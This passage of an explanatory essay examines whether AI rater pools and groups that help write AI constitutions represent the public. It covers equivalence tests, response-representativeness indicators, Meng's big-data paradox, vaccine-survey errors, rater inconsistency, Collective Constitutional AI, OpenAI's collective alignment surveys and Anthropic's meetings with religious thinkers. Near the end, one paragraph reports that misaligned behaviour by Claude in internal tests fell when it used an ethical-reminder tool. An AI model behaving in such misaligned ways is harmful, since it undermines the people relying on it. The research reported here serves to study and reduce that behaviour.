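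*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) has since explored vicarious annotation as a way to understand disagreement between raters, with AI safety among the intended uses. Software can also make the predictions. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) trained a model on people's ratings, demographics and survey answers. The model predicted a target group's average rating of offensive text 22% better than a baseline did, but this approach still requires ratings from members of the group.

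### Using predictions as preference data

Consumer research provides the closest parallel to the comparisons used in AI training. In *Predicted preference conjoint analysis*, Radas and Prelec (2021) showed American crowdworkers pairs of products, such as two fitness trackers with different prices and features. The workers chose one product from each pair and estimated what percentage of their peers would make the same choice. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the workers' own choices and another to the choices the workers expected most of their peers to make. Both models predicted the share of people who would choose each product in new sets of products, much as a reward model scores answers that no rater has seen.

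In three experiments with 55 to 66 people each, the model based on people's predictions was off by an average of 12 percentage points, and the model based on their own choices by 21. In a fourth experiment, which tested the models against 73 new people, the average errors were about 12 and 18 points. But in the first three experiments, the own-choice model did little better than guessing that every product in a set was equally popular, which would have been off by about 22 points. The own-choice model often predicted near-unanimity where people were divided, so a better model of the same choices might have been much closer in accuracy to the prediction-based one.

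The wording of the question would also matter in AI training. Suppose 60% of the public prefers answer A, and each rater knows 20 people who are typical of the public. If the developer asks which answer most of those people would prefer, about 81% of raters will choose A. This helps identify the majority's choice, but a reward model trained on these responses would learn that the public is split 81 to 19. A developer who wants the real split should ask each rater how many of the 20 would prefer A and train on the average.

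Coyne suggests wording such as "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" when raters are meant to give evidence about other people's views. But none of these studies trained a language model on informants' reports and then asked the public to judge the result.

People may also not know what their friends think of chatbot replies. Voters talk about candidates for months, but their expectations can still be poor predictors when an election is far off. In Rothschild and Wolfers's separate collection of polls from several countries, voters' expectations more than 180 days before the vote identified the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for voting intentions. Rothschild and Wolfers don't know why. If the reason is that people had not yet discussed the election, informants may do badly on chatbots too, since few people discuss with friends how a chatbot should word a refusal.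 Informants seem more promising for matters such as rudeness or swearing, because people have often seen their friends react to them.

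## Testing whether a group represents a public

However a developer chooses its raters, it can check whether they represent the public by asking a more trustworthy sample of the public some of the same questions. If a panel is going to judge 5,000 replies, the developer can have both groups judge a few dozen chosen at random. If the two groups agree closely enough, the panel can judge the rest alone.

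### A procedure to follow

Suppose a developer has a panel of 300 people and wants to know whether adults in one country accept a chatbot that swears or jokes about religion. The test could go like this:

1. Name the target population and the target quantity. Here they are the country's adults and the share of them who accept each reply.
2. Obtain a benchmark, meaning a sample of that population that deserves more trust than the panel. The developer could write to 1,000 or more random addresses, chase the people who don't answer, and lend tablets to people without internet access.
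3. Set a tolerable margin before seeing any results, such as ten percentage points. A developer who sets it afterwards can always find a margin that the panel meets.
4. Ask both groups the same questions in the same words, and compare their answers as well as their demographics. The questions should not be ones the developer used to select the panel.
5. Repeat the comparison within subgroups. If the panel's men are 15 points more tolerant than the country's men and its women 15 points less tolerant than the country's women, the overall figure may look perfect.
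6. Compare the decisions that would follow. If the chatbot will swear only where a majority accepts it, a panel at 52% and a public at 48% lead to different decisions. A panel at 90% and a public at 75% lead to the same one.

The second step is the hardest because there is no official count of how many people find a reply offensive, as there is for votes and vaccinations. So the best available benchmark is another survey, and many of the people invited to take it will decline. If they decline for the same reasons that kept people out of the panel, the survey respondents and the panel will agree with each other but both misrepresent the public.

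### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Finding no significant difference between a small panel and the public in an ordinary significance test is almost no evidence that the panel is representative. Suppose the public is known to split 50/50 on whether a joke is acceptable, and 17 of 30 raters (57%) accept it. The difference is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 42% to 72%, so people like those on the panel could be 20 points more tolerant than the public.

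Even if such people really were ten points more tolerant, the ordinary test would miss the difference about 82% of the time with 30 raters. The test assumes there is no difference unless the data provide strong evidence of one, so the easiest way to pass is to collect very little data. With large pools, the test can detect trivial differences. If 52% of 10,000 raters accept the joke, the difference from 50% is highly significant but probably too small to matter.

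An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the panel is not good enough and makes the developer disprove it. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of ten points and a public at 50%, they work like this:

- The first test assumes that the panel's true share is 40% or lower, and checks whether the panel's answers are too high for that to be plausible.
- The second assumes that the true share is 60% or higher, and checks whether the answers are too low for that.

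The panel passes only if both tests reject their assumption at the 5% level. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. Since the true share can't be both too low and too high, the chance of wrongly passing a panel is still at most about 5%. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic medicine delivers about the same dose as the original.

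If 160 of the 300 panel members (53%) accept the joke, the interval runs from about 49% to 58% and the panel passes. A panel of 30 can't pass, however its members answer. Its interval is too wide to fit inside the margin unless the members are nearly unanimous, and then their result is too far from 50%. Near an even split, a panel needs about 68 raters for the interval to fit, and a panel of that size would pass only if it matched the public almost exactly.

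To have a good chance of passing, a representative panel needs more people. If the true difference is zero, the number needed for an 80% chance is

raters needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The first number comes from the 5% level of each test. The second comes from the 80% chance of passing, which leaves a 10% chance of failing at each end. With p at 0.5 and a margin of 0.10, the answer is about 214. Changing the assumptions changes the number a good deal:

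| Situation | Raters needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Public known to split 50/50, no true difference, ten-point margin | 214 |
| The same, but the public's split comes from a random sample of 1,000 | 272 |
| The same as the first row, but the panel truly differs by 5 points | 618 |
| The same as the first row, but with a five-point margin | 856 |
| The same as the first row, but the public splits 90/10 | 77 |

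These figures apply to independent raters with equal weight, so a pool in which a few raters supply most of the ratings needs more people. They also apply to each subgroup that the developer wants to test. A proportionate panel would need about 4,300 people to include 214 from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the developer would have to recruit extra members of that group or accept a wider margin.

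Even a perfectly representative panel is likely to fail if it has to pass on every one of many questions. If it has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 unrelated questions, it has only about a 1% chance of passing on all of them. The developer should decide in advance how many questions the panel has to pass, or set a margin for the average error across all of them.

### Comparing whole distributions

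For a question with more than two possible answers, the developer needs to measure how far the panel's answers are from the public's. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares for each answer. It equals the smallest share of the panel that would have to change their answers to match the public.

Suppose the public rates the rudeness of a reply on a five-point scale, and 20% choose each point. Of 30 panel members, 9 choose the first point, 8 the second, 6 the third, 4 the fourth and 3 the fifth. Five of the 30 would have to change their answers for the panel to match the public, so the distance is 17%.

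To interpret a panel's distance from a benchmark sample of the public, a developer needs to know how much distance chance alone would produce. The developer can estimate this by splitting the benchmark sample in half at random, repeatedly drawing random groups of the panel's size from one half, and measuring their distance from the other. The groups should match the panel's size because smaller groups typically differ more by chance. With a benchmark of 1,000 people, two halves of 500 would typically be about 5% apart, while a random group of 30 would typically be about 15% away from a half, and a group of 300 about 6%. A distance of 17% is therefore ordinary for a panel of 30, although comparing it with the 5% between halves would make the panel seem three times as far from the public as it ought to be. For a panel of 300, the same distance would be a clear warning.

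A panel that matches this baseline is no further from the public than a random panel of the same size, but a random panel of 30 people can still be far from the public. The developer therefore also needs to set a maximum acceptable distance.

Total variation doesn't measure how far apart answers are. If a fifth of a panel chose 4 where the public would choose 5, the distance would be 20%, the same as if they had chosen 1. The earth mover's distance measures how many points the answers have to move on average, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. It is usually the better choice for ratings, while total variation suits answers with no natural order.

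Comparing only the majority's answers can hide a serious mismatch between a group and the public. In Eckman and colleagues' simulation, an unbalanced rater pool distorted the estimated share of raters answering yes but hardly changed the majority's yes/no verdicts. The distortion grew as the simulation's two kinds of rater became more different.

### Checking who took part

Comparing answers requires a benchmark survey. If the developer can't afford one yet, it can at least check how evenly different kinds of people took part. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed a single number for this:

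R = 1 − 2S

S is the standard deviation of people's chances of responding. If everybody is equally likely to respond, S is 0 and R is 1. If half the population always responds and the other half never does, S is 0.5 and R is 0.

R also limits how wrong the survey can be. For a yes/no question on which the public is evenly divided,

largest possible bias = (1 − R) / (4 × average response rate)

Suppose a population has equal numbers of city and country dwellers, and 60% of the city dwellers and 40% of the country dwellers respond. S is then 0.1 and R is 0.8, so the bias can't be more than 0.2/2, or ten percentage points. It would reach ten points if every city dweller said yes and every country dweller said no.

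Researchers at Statistics Netherlands wanted this measure because response rates can mislead. In a Dutch survey from 1998, 47% of the sample had responded after one month and 60% after two. Official registers showed that 15.0% of the whole sample had a parent born abroad. Among respondents, the figure was 12.9% after one month and 12.5% after two, so the extra month made the respondents slightly less representative.

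A later Dutch experiment compared two ways of following up people who hadn't responded to a survey. Sending selected interviewers back with the full questionnaire made the respondents more representative, but offering a questionnaire of one to three minutes by web, post or phone mostly brought in more of the kinds of people who had already answered.

R has two weaknesses that matter for rater pools. Researchers have to estimate people's chances of responding from background traits such as age and region, so R, like quotas and weights, misses differences within each group. If only people who enjoy chatbots sign up, in equal proportions from every age group and region, R will be a perfect 1. R also tends to be too high in small samples. Schouten and colleagues point out that with a sample of ten, no trait would show a significant link with response, and R would be 1.

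The second weakness is that R stays high when very few people take part, even if they are unrepresentative. If one adult in 1,000 joins a pool, R can't fall below about 0.94, even if the pool contains only people who would say yes. To guarantee a bias of at most ten percentage points, R would have to be at least 0.9996. A developer using a crowdwork platform therefore can't rely on a high R without also calculating the largest possible bias.

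The original method also needs information about the people who didn't respond, which a volunteer pool can't supply. *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response using population-level information* (Bianchi, Shlomo and colleagues, 2019) develops versions that need only population totals, such as census counts.

### How 250,000 volunteers can be worth 40 people

A very large pool can still represent the public badly, and Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how badly:

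error of the sample's average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which is 0.5 when a yes/no question splits the public evenly. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between what a person would answer and whether that person is in the sample. If people who would say yes are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the sample overestimates the share of yes answers.

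The formula holds however the sample was selected, because it only rearranges the definitions of an average and a correlation. It does assume that people's recorded answers are accurate. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and the difference is tiny when the population is large.

Suppose 250,000 people from a country of 250 million adults volunteer to rate a chatbot, so f is 0.001. The public is evenly split on a question, and ρ is 0.005. Then

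error = 0.005 × √(0.999/0.001) × 0.5 = 0.079

In the pool, 57.9% are in favour, but the true figure is 50%. The usual 95% confidence interval would be only 0.2 points either way, so the developer would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this effect, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

The number of randomly chosen people who would give the same typical error is approximately

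f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

This comes to about 40. In Meng's own example, a 2016 pre-election survey, the correlation for reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as informative as answers from about 400 randomly chosen people.

A correlation of 0.005 is not negligible when so few people take part. To get 57.9% in the example, people who would say yes have to be about 38% more likely to volunteer than people who would say no. At this participation rate, ρ can't exceed 0.032, the value it would have if only people who would say yes volunteered.

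Recruiting more volunteers does not necessarily reduce the error. If yes-sayers remain 38% more likely to join, 57.9% of the pool will still say yes, however many more people sign up. The error would fall to 2.5 points if the pool grew to 2.5 million while ρ stayed at 0.005, but there is no particular reason for ρ to stay the same.

A developer can't estimate ρ from the pool alone, because the pool contains no data on people who didn't take part. The developer also needs a benchmark, or an estimate from a similar earlier study. An earlier estimate may be useful because the same kinds of people often keep declining to take part. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's method to a poll on the 2024 American presidential election and found that states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Trump's predicted share of the vote.

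### Three vaccine surveys and an official count

The rollout of COVID-19 vaccines gave statisticians a rare chance to test whether survey samples represented the public, because health authorities counted the doses while people reported in several surveys whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The table shows how far each survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by mid-May 2021.

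| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey estimated national vaccine uptake about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. The CDC's count also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they assumed it was off by 5% or 10%.

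The Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake partly because too few people with no more than a high-school education answered it, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. They made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the sample, even after weighting, because the survey didn't weight by education. But the Census survey did weight by education and race, and it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points.

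Another comparison suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted the Axios-Ipsos answers from a March wave using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey's basic weighting. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate was 11 points too high at the time. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither.

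A small survey isn't necessarily more accurate than a large one. Two of the three other small and medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59, and half were off by at least 9.8 percentage points. A developer who buys an ordinary survey as a benchmark could get errors like these. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found average errors of 37 points in a Facebook-based survey with about 25,000 respondents and 14 points in a designed survey with about 2,700.

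Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the American Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination. But they designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places, and a constant bias cancels out of such comparisons. By early May, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. They calculate that, by the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well. The size of the random sample that the survey could match therefore depended on the target quantity, from fewer than ten people for the vaccination rate itself to thousands for the ranking of states.

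Bradley and colleagues reply that the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides have a point, since a survey can rank states well and still get the speed of a trend wrong.

If crowdworkers rate every chatbot ten points higher than the public does, their ratings will overestimate how many people are satisfied but still rank the chatbots correctly. If they like long answers more than the public does, they will favour the wordiest model and may get the ranking wrong too. A developer that only needs a ranking should test whether the crowdworkers' ranking matches the public's.

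### Whether the answers are opinions

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's formula can't separate errors caused by an unrepresentative sample from errors in people's answers, such as misremembering a vaccination. On opinion questions, a person with no view may give an answer because the form requires one. A panel could match a benchmark perfectly on such a question because both groups are answering more or less at random.

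Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this by checking whether raters agreed with themselves. They used PRISM, whose participants scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100, and a dataset about harmful requests from *PluriHarms* by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). Li, Mire and colleagues chose 150 requests, most of them borderline, and asked 100 people recruited through Prolific to rate them all from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

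Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 such pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 20% in the main text and 55% in an appendix for the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear how common inconsistency is there.

One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different words.

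The researchers sorted 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply inconsistent scores. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion, for example about a greeting. Another 14 looked like opinions made up on the spot about replies that could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

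The researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't show that most ratings are meaningless. PRISM participants also often scored several replies side by side, so the same greeting might have deserved a lower score next to a better reply. In PluriHarms, when two requests meant the same thing, a person's ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. The larger differences are a problem for a developer, but most people were roughly consistent. This evidence comes from only three pairs of equivalent requests.

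### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They used a different measure of inconsistency for this result. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by how much that person's ratings varied in random groups of requests. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

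They then split the raters at the median ratio. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters from the consistent half, the inconsistent half or the whole pool, and took a majority vote on whether the request scored above or below 50. The verdict differed from the whole pool's on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they used only consistent raters, and on 11 when they used only inconsistent ones. Together these make 28 of 150, or about 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. If so, it overstates the effect of removing the inconsistent raters.

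Some verdicts would also change by chance. If 60% of raters consider a request harmful, two random groups of five will reach different verdicts about 43% of the time. Repeating the draw many times reduces this noise, but the choice of 50 people from 100 still matters on borderline requests. The natural baseline would be the number of verdicts that change when a random half of the raters replaces the whole pool. Ghafouri and colleagues compare only halves chosen by consistency.

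The consistent half of the raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half, a difference far too large to be chance. Keeping only the consistent half would therefore raise the whole pool's average by about 6.6 points. Yet age, sex, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer who filtered the raters and then checked the demographics would probably see little change, even though the panel had become substantially stricter.

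Whether this makes the panel less representative depends on why the inconsistent raters were more lenient. They may have often answered at random. Random answers on this scale average about 50, so they pull ratings of dangerous requests down and ratings of harmless ones up. Suppose careful raters give dangerous requests an average of 80 and harmless ones 20. Someone who answers half of each kind at random will average about 65 and 35. A more permissive person would rate both kinds lower, perhaps 65 and 5. A developer could look for these patterns before removing anyone. Filtering probably brings the panel closer to what people think if the inconsistent raters' averages shift toward 50, but it removes a real point of view if they are lower for both kinds.

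The ratio may also penalise a reasonable way of judging. Suppose one rater gives every request about self-harm a 90 and every request about hacking a 10, while another gives severe requests a 90 and mild ones a 10, whatever the theme. The first rater has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. The second has a ratio of about 1 and looks like someone answering at random, even though they applied a clear rule to every request. PluriHarms includes both mild and severe requests by design, so the filter could favour people who react to the topic over people who weigh the details.

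Repeating questions is a fairer test, because a person who has a view should give roughly the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Even then, removing people is a blunt response, because someone who has no opinion about greetings may have firm and stable opinions about assisted dying. The developer could instead drop the questions on which most people contradict themselves, give unstable answers less weight, or offer a "no opinion" option. If 30 people in 100 have no view and answer at random while the other 70 split 60/40, the result will be about 57 to 43. Removing the 30 recovers the 60/40 split, but it hides that nearly a third of the public has no opinion, which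 the developer may want to know before training a model to take a side.

If a developer filters its panel, it should apply the same filter to the benchmark sample. Otherwise it compares the panel's most consistent members with the whole public, and any difference could come from the filter rather than the choice of panel.

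## Small groups that write or advise on AI constitutions

A developer can test a panel of raters by asking a better sample of the public to judge the same replies. A group that helps to write a constitution is harder to test, because it produces a text, and somebody has to put its members' views into words. The stakes are also higher, because a single sentence of a constitution can affect every conversation to which it applies, whereas a rater's choice is one record among thousands.

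Company employees do most of the writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. Its writers call it the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and expect to revise it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that the acknowledgements list 15 outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, objects that the document's designers wrote it without a public mandate, whereas a nation's constitution usually gets its authority from the consent of the people it governs.

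Developers have tried to involve outsiders through a public vote on proposed rules, a survey of reactions to sample replies, and private meetings with invited thinkers.

### A constitution from a public vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the votes into a constitution and trained a model on it.

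They worked with a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but 42% had not. If the filter removed about 42% of people, and their support for a rule would have been 20 points lower than everyone else's, the sample would overstate national support by about eight points.

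The participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start with, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add one. Altogether the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers then turned the statements into clauses:

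1. They removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a new constitution could not give the model that ability.
2. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by how well both groups liked it.
3. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.
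4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The result was a 75-clause constitution, which Sana and colleagues later used to judge the model they had trained on a panel of 145.

The score in the second step is called group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

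The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, so a statement needed about 85% support in both groups, or more in one to offset less in the other. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also nearly gives the small group a veto. If one group had only a tenth of the participants, a statement with 100% support in the large group and 70% in the small one would have failed, even though 97% of all participants agreed with it.

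The scores were also imprecise. If the votes had been spread evenly across the 275 statements, each would have had about 139 voters. With two groups of equal size, a score near the cut-off would have a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off fell in the middle of the range, and some statements were probably included or left out because of who happened to vote on them.

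### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model with the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model with Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

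The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Raters found the models about equally helpful and slightly preferred Anthropic's version on harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

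On political survey questions, the public model's answers resembled Americans' answers less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the clauses on impartiality. People can want a chatbot not to give opinions, so a model can follow the public's wishes without giving the answers the public would give.

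The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. The raters who compared the models came from a crowdwork company rather than from the 1,002 participants, so the comparison can't show whether the people who voted for the rules would have liked the resulting model.

### OpenAI's survey of sample replies

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 questions on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four sample replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask participants to write rules or to read its whole Model Spec. It had chosen the questions and generated most of the replies to cover a range of opinions.

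OpenAI then instructed a reasoning model to rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it might seem. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people without reading the Spec. OpenAI could check this by repeating the ranking without the Spec, or with a version that reverses the contested rules. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be little evidence of what people thought of the Spec.

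OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. A reasoning model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the responses and proposed changes by hand. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

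Employees then adopted some of the proposals, including clarifications where participants wanted what the Spec already intended. They postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or as impractical. They were less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. They also considered risks that people can't see when they judge one reply at a time. For example, someone who likes a persuasive political message may not have thought about a million versions of it, each aimed at a different voter, and someone who approves of erotica may not have considered children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

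These are reasonable grounds for caution, and also for going back to the participants. OpenAI never showed them the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether it understood their views correctly or whether they would have changed their minds after hearing about the risks.

### CoVal and the reasons behind a preference

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to find out why people preferred some replies to others. For each question, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this), and could add their own. When the question was whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for instance, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

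After cleaning, the data covered 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria, averaging about 17 participants per question. That is a small sample for measuring public opinion on any one question, since even 17 randomly chosen people would give a standard error of 12 percentage points on a 60/40 split.

The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict with one another. To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues add up a contribution from each criterion that it meets:

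contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. The formula gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. Only the author of a new criterion rated it, so one person who writes a criterion and gives it a 10 has as much effect as 16 people who give a ready-made criterion an average of 5.

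A shorter list keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per question, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One question came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". The shorter list included affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people around the world would reject that criterion, and the list doesn't show how many participants did.

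To test the scores, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the first survey, ranked new replies to 140 of the questions. A typical rater preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more than 60% of the time, with similar results for old and new participants. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking, which is easier to predict than a single person's choice, in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria seem to apply beyond the people who wrote them, at least to other people who join such studies.

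CoVal does not itself change the Model Spec. It presents the criteria as the participants' views rather than OpenAI's, and it doesn't treat a higher score as always better. Its main advantage over a ranking is that readers can see which criterion produced a result and argue about whether that criterion should count.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company said it wanted to learn how good character forms and withstands pressure, not to make Claude follow any one tradition.

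According to Elizabeth Dias, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah began his outreach with Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist who he thought might be open-minded about AI consciousness. The philosopher Peter Singer helped introduce them. Dias interviewed 20 of the thinkers for a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, which also appeared in The Indian Express as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

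In late March 2026, about 15 Christian thinkers spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters. They were Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business, and they discussed how Claude should answer grieving users and whether it could be a "child of God" (Business Report, 2026, reprinting The Washington Post). According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Greg Cootsona, who runs the organisation AI and Faith, received his invitation by email. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, received his through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. An April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. NDTV Profit's *A Hindu Monk, An AI Lab And Claude* (2026) reports that Swami Sarvapriyananda, one of the Hindu thinkers Anthropic consulted, had an online interview before he was invited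 to San Francisco.

Referrals and interviews are a sensible way to find experts, since people usually know who is good in their own field, but a poor way to find a cross-section of believers, because people tend to recommend others who think like them.

In one discussion, scholars of character formation talked about how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to test a tool that Claude could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour became markedly less common in several internal tests. When Anthropic published this account in May, it was still studying how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. Testing a tool that returned a neutral message would help separate the two effects.

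In an experiment like this, it doesn't matter whether the scholars were typical of anyone, because an idea about training that passes a good test is useful whoever suggested it. But it would matter if they helped decide what the constitution should say about a contested question such as abortion, because a test can't show whose values are right.

### Ethics washing and the effect on the constitution

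Scientific American raises the possibility that the meetings were "ethics washing", in which a company uses religion's moral authority to improve its reputation. Green rejects the charge, saying that he found the staff sincere and arguing that religious thinkers would quickly notice a pretence. He also told The Washington Post, in remarks reproduced in Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, that some participants had at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. In an account from AI and Faith that supports his impression, a participant recalls someone at Anthropic admitting, "We can’t answer these big questions ourselves."

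Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests looking at what such companies do and what their business model rewards, rather than trying to work out whether their executives are sincere. This seems better, since a company can listen sincerely and then ignore the advice. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing participants' recommendations and what it did about each one.

Participants told Scientific American that the March meetings were supposed to help refine Claude's constitution. Anthropic says only that the conversations might inform the constitution, and it names no passage that changed. Green recalls that people in his meeting were keen to listen but unsure what to do with what they heard. The clearest known result is therefore the reminder tool, which affected Claude's behavior in tests, not the text of its constitution.

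Outsiders cannot easily learn more, because many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company wanted key parts of many conversations to remain confidential. Dias reports that one purpose of the discussions was to raise the possibility that AI models are conscious. Many of the thinkers arrived sceptical and left ready to take the idea seriously. They may have had good reasons, but Anthropic's staff had spent a day presenting the case to them, so their opinions were no longer independent evidence of what religious thinkers believe about AI consciousness.

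Some scholars doubt that anyone can extract a religion's values this way. In The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religion as a set of rules separate from how believers live. Many Catholics, for example, use contraception although their church teaches against it, so a theologian and an ordinary parish might give a developer different answers. Paolo Carozza, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, warns that combining religious traditions in AI could make the traditions more alike. A public vote has a similar problem if it keeps only the statements that every group accepts.

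### Who decided, and what outsiders can check

| Route | Who chose the group | What the group could decide | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public vote | The researchers, through a survey company | Which statements scored highest, but not the cut-off or final wording | Individual votes, consensus scores and the match on four traits |
| OpenAI's survey and CoVal | OpenAI | Nothing directly; employees chose the changes | Published responses and summary demographics |
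| Anthropic's meetings | Anthropic, partly through referrals | Nothing directly | What Anthropic and individual participants choose to disclose |
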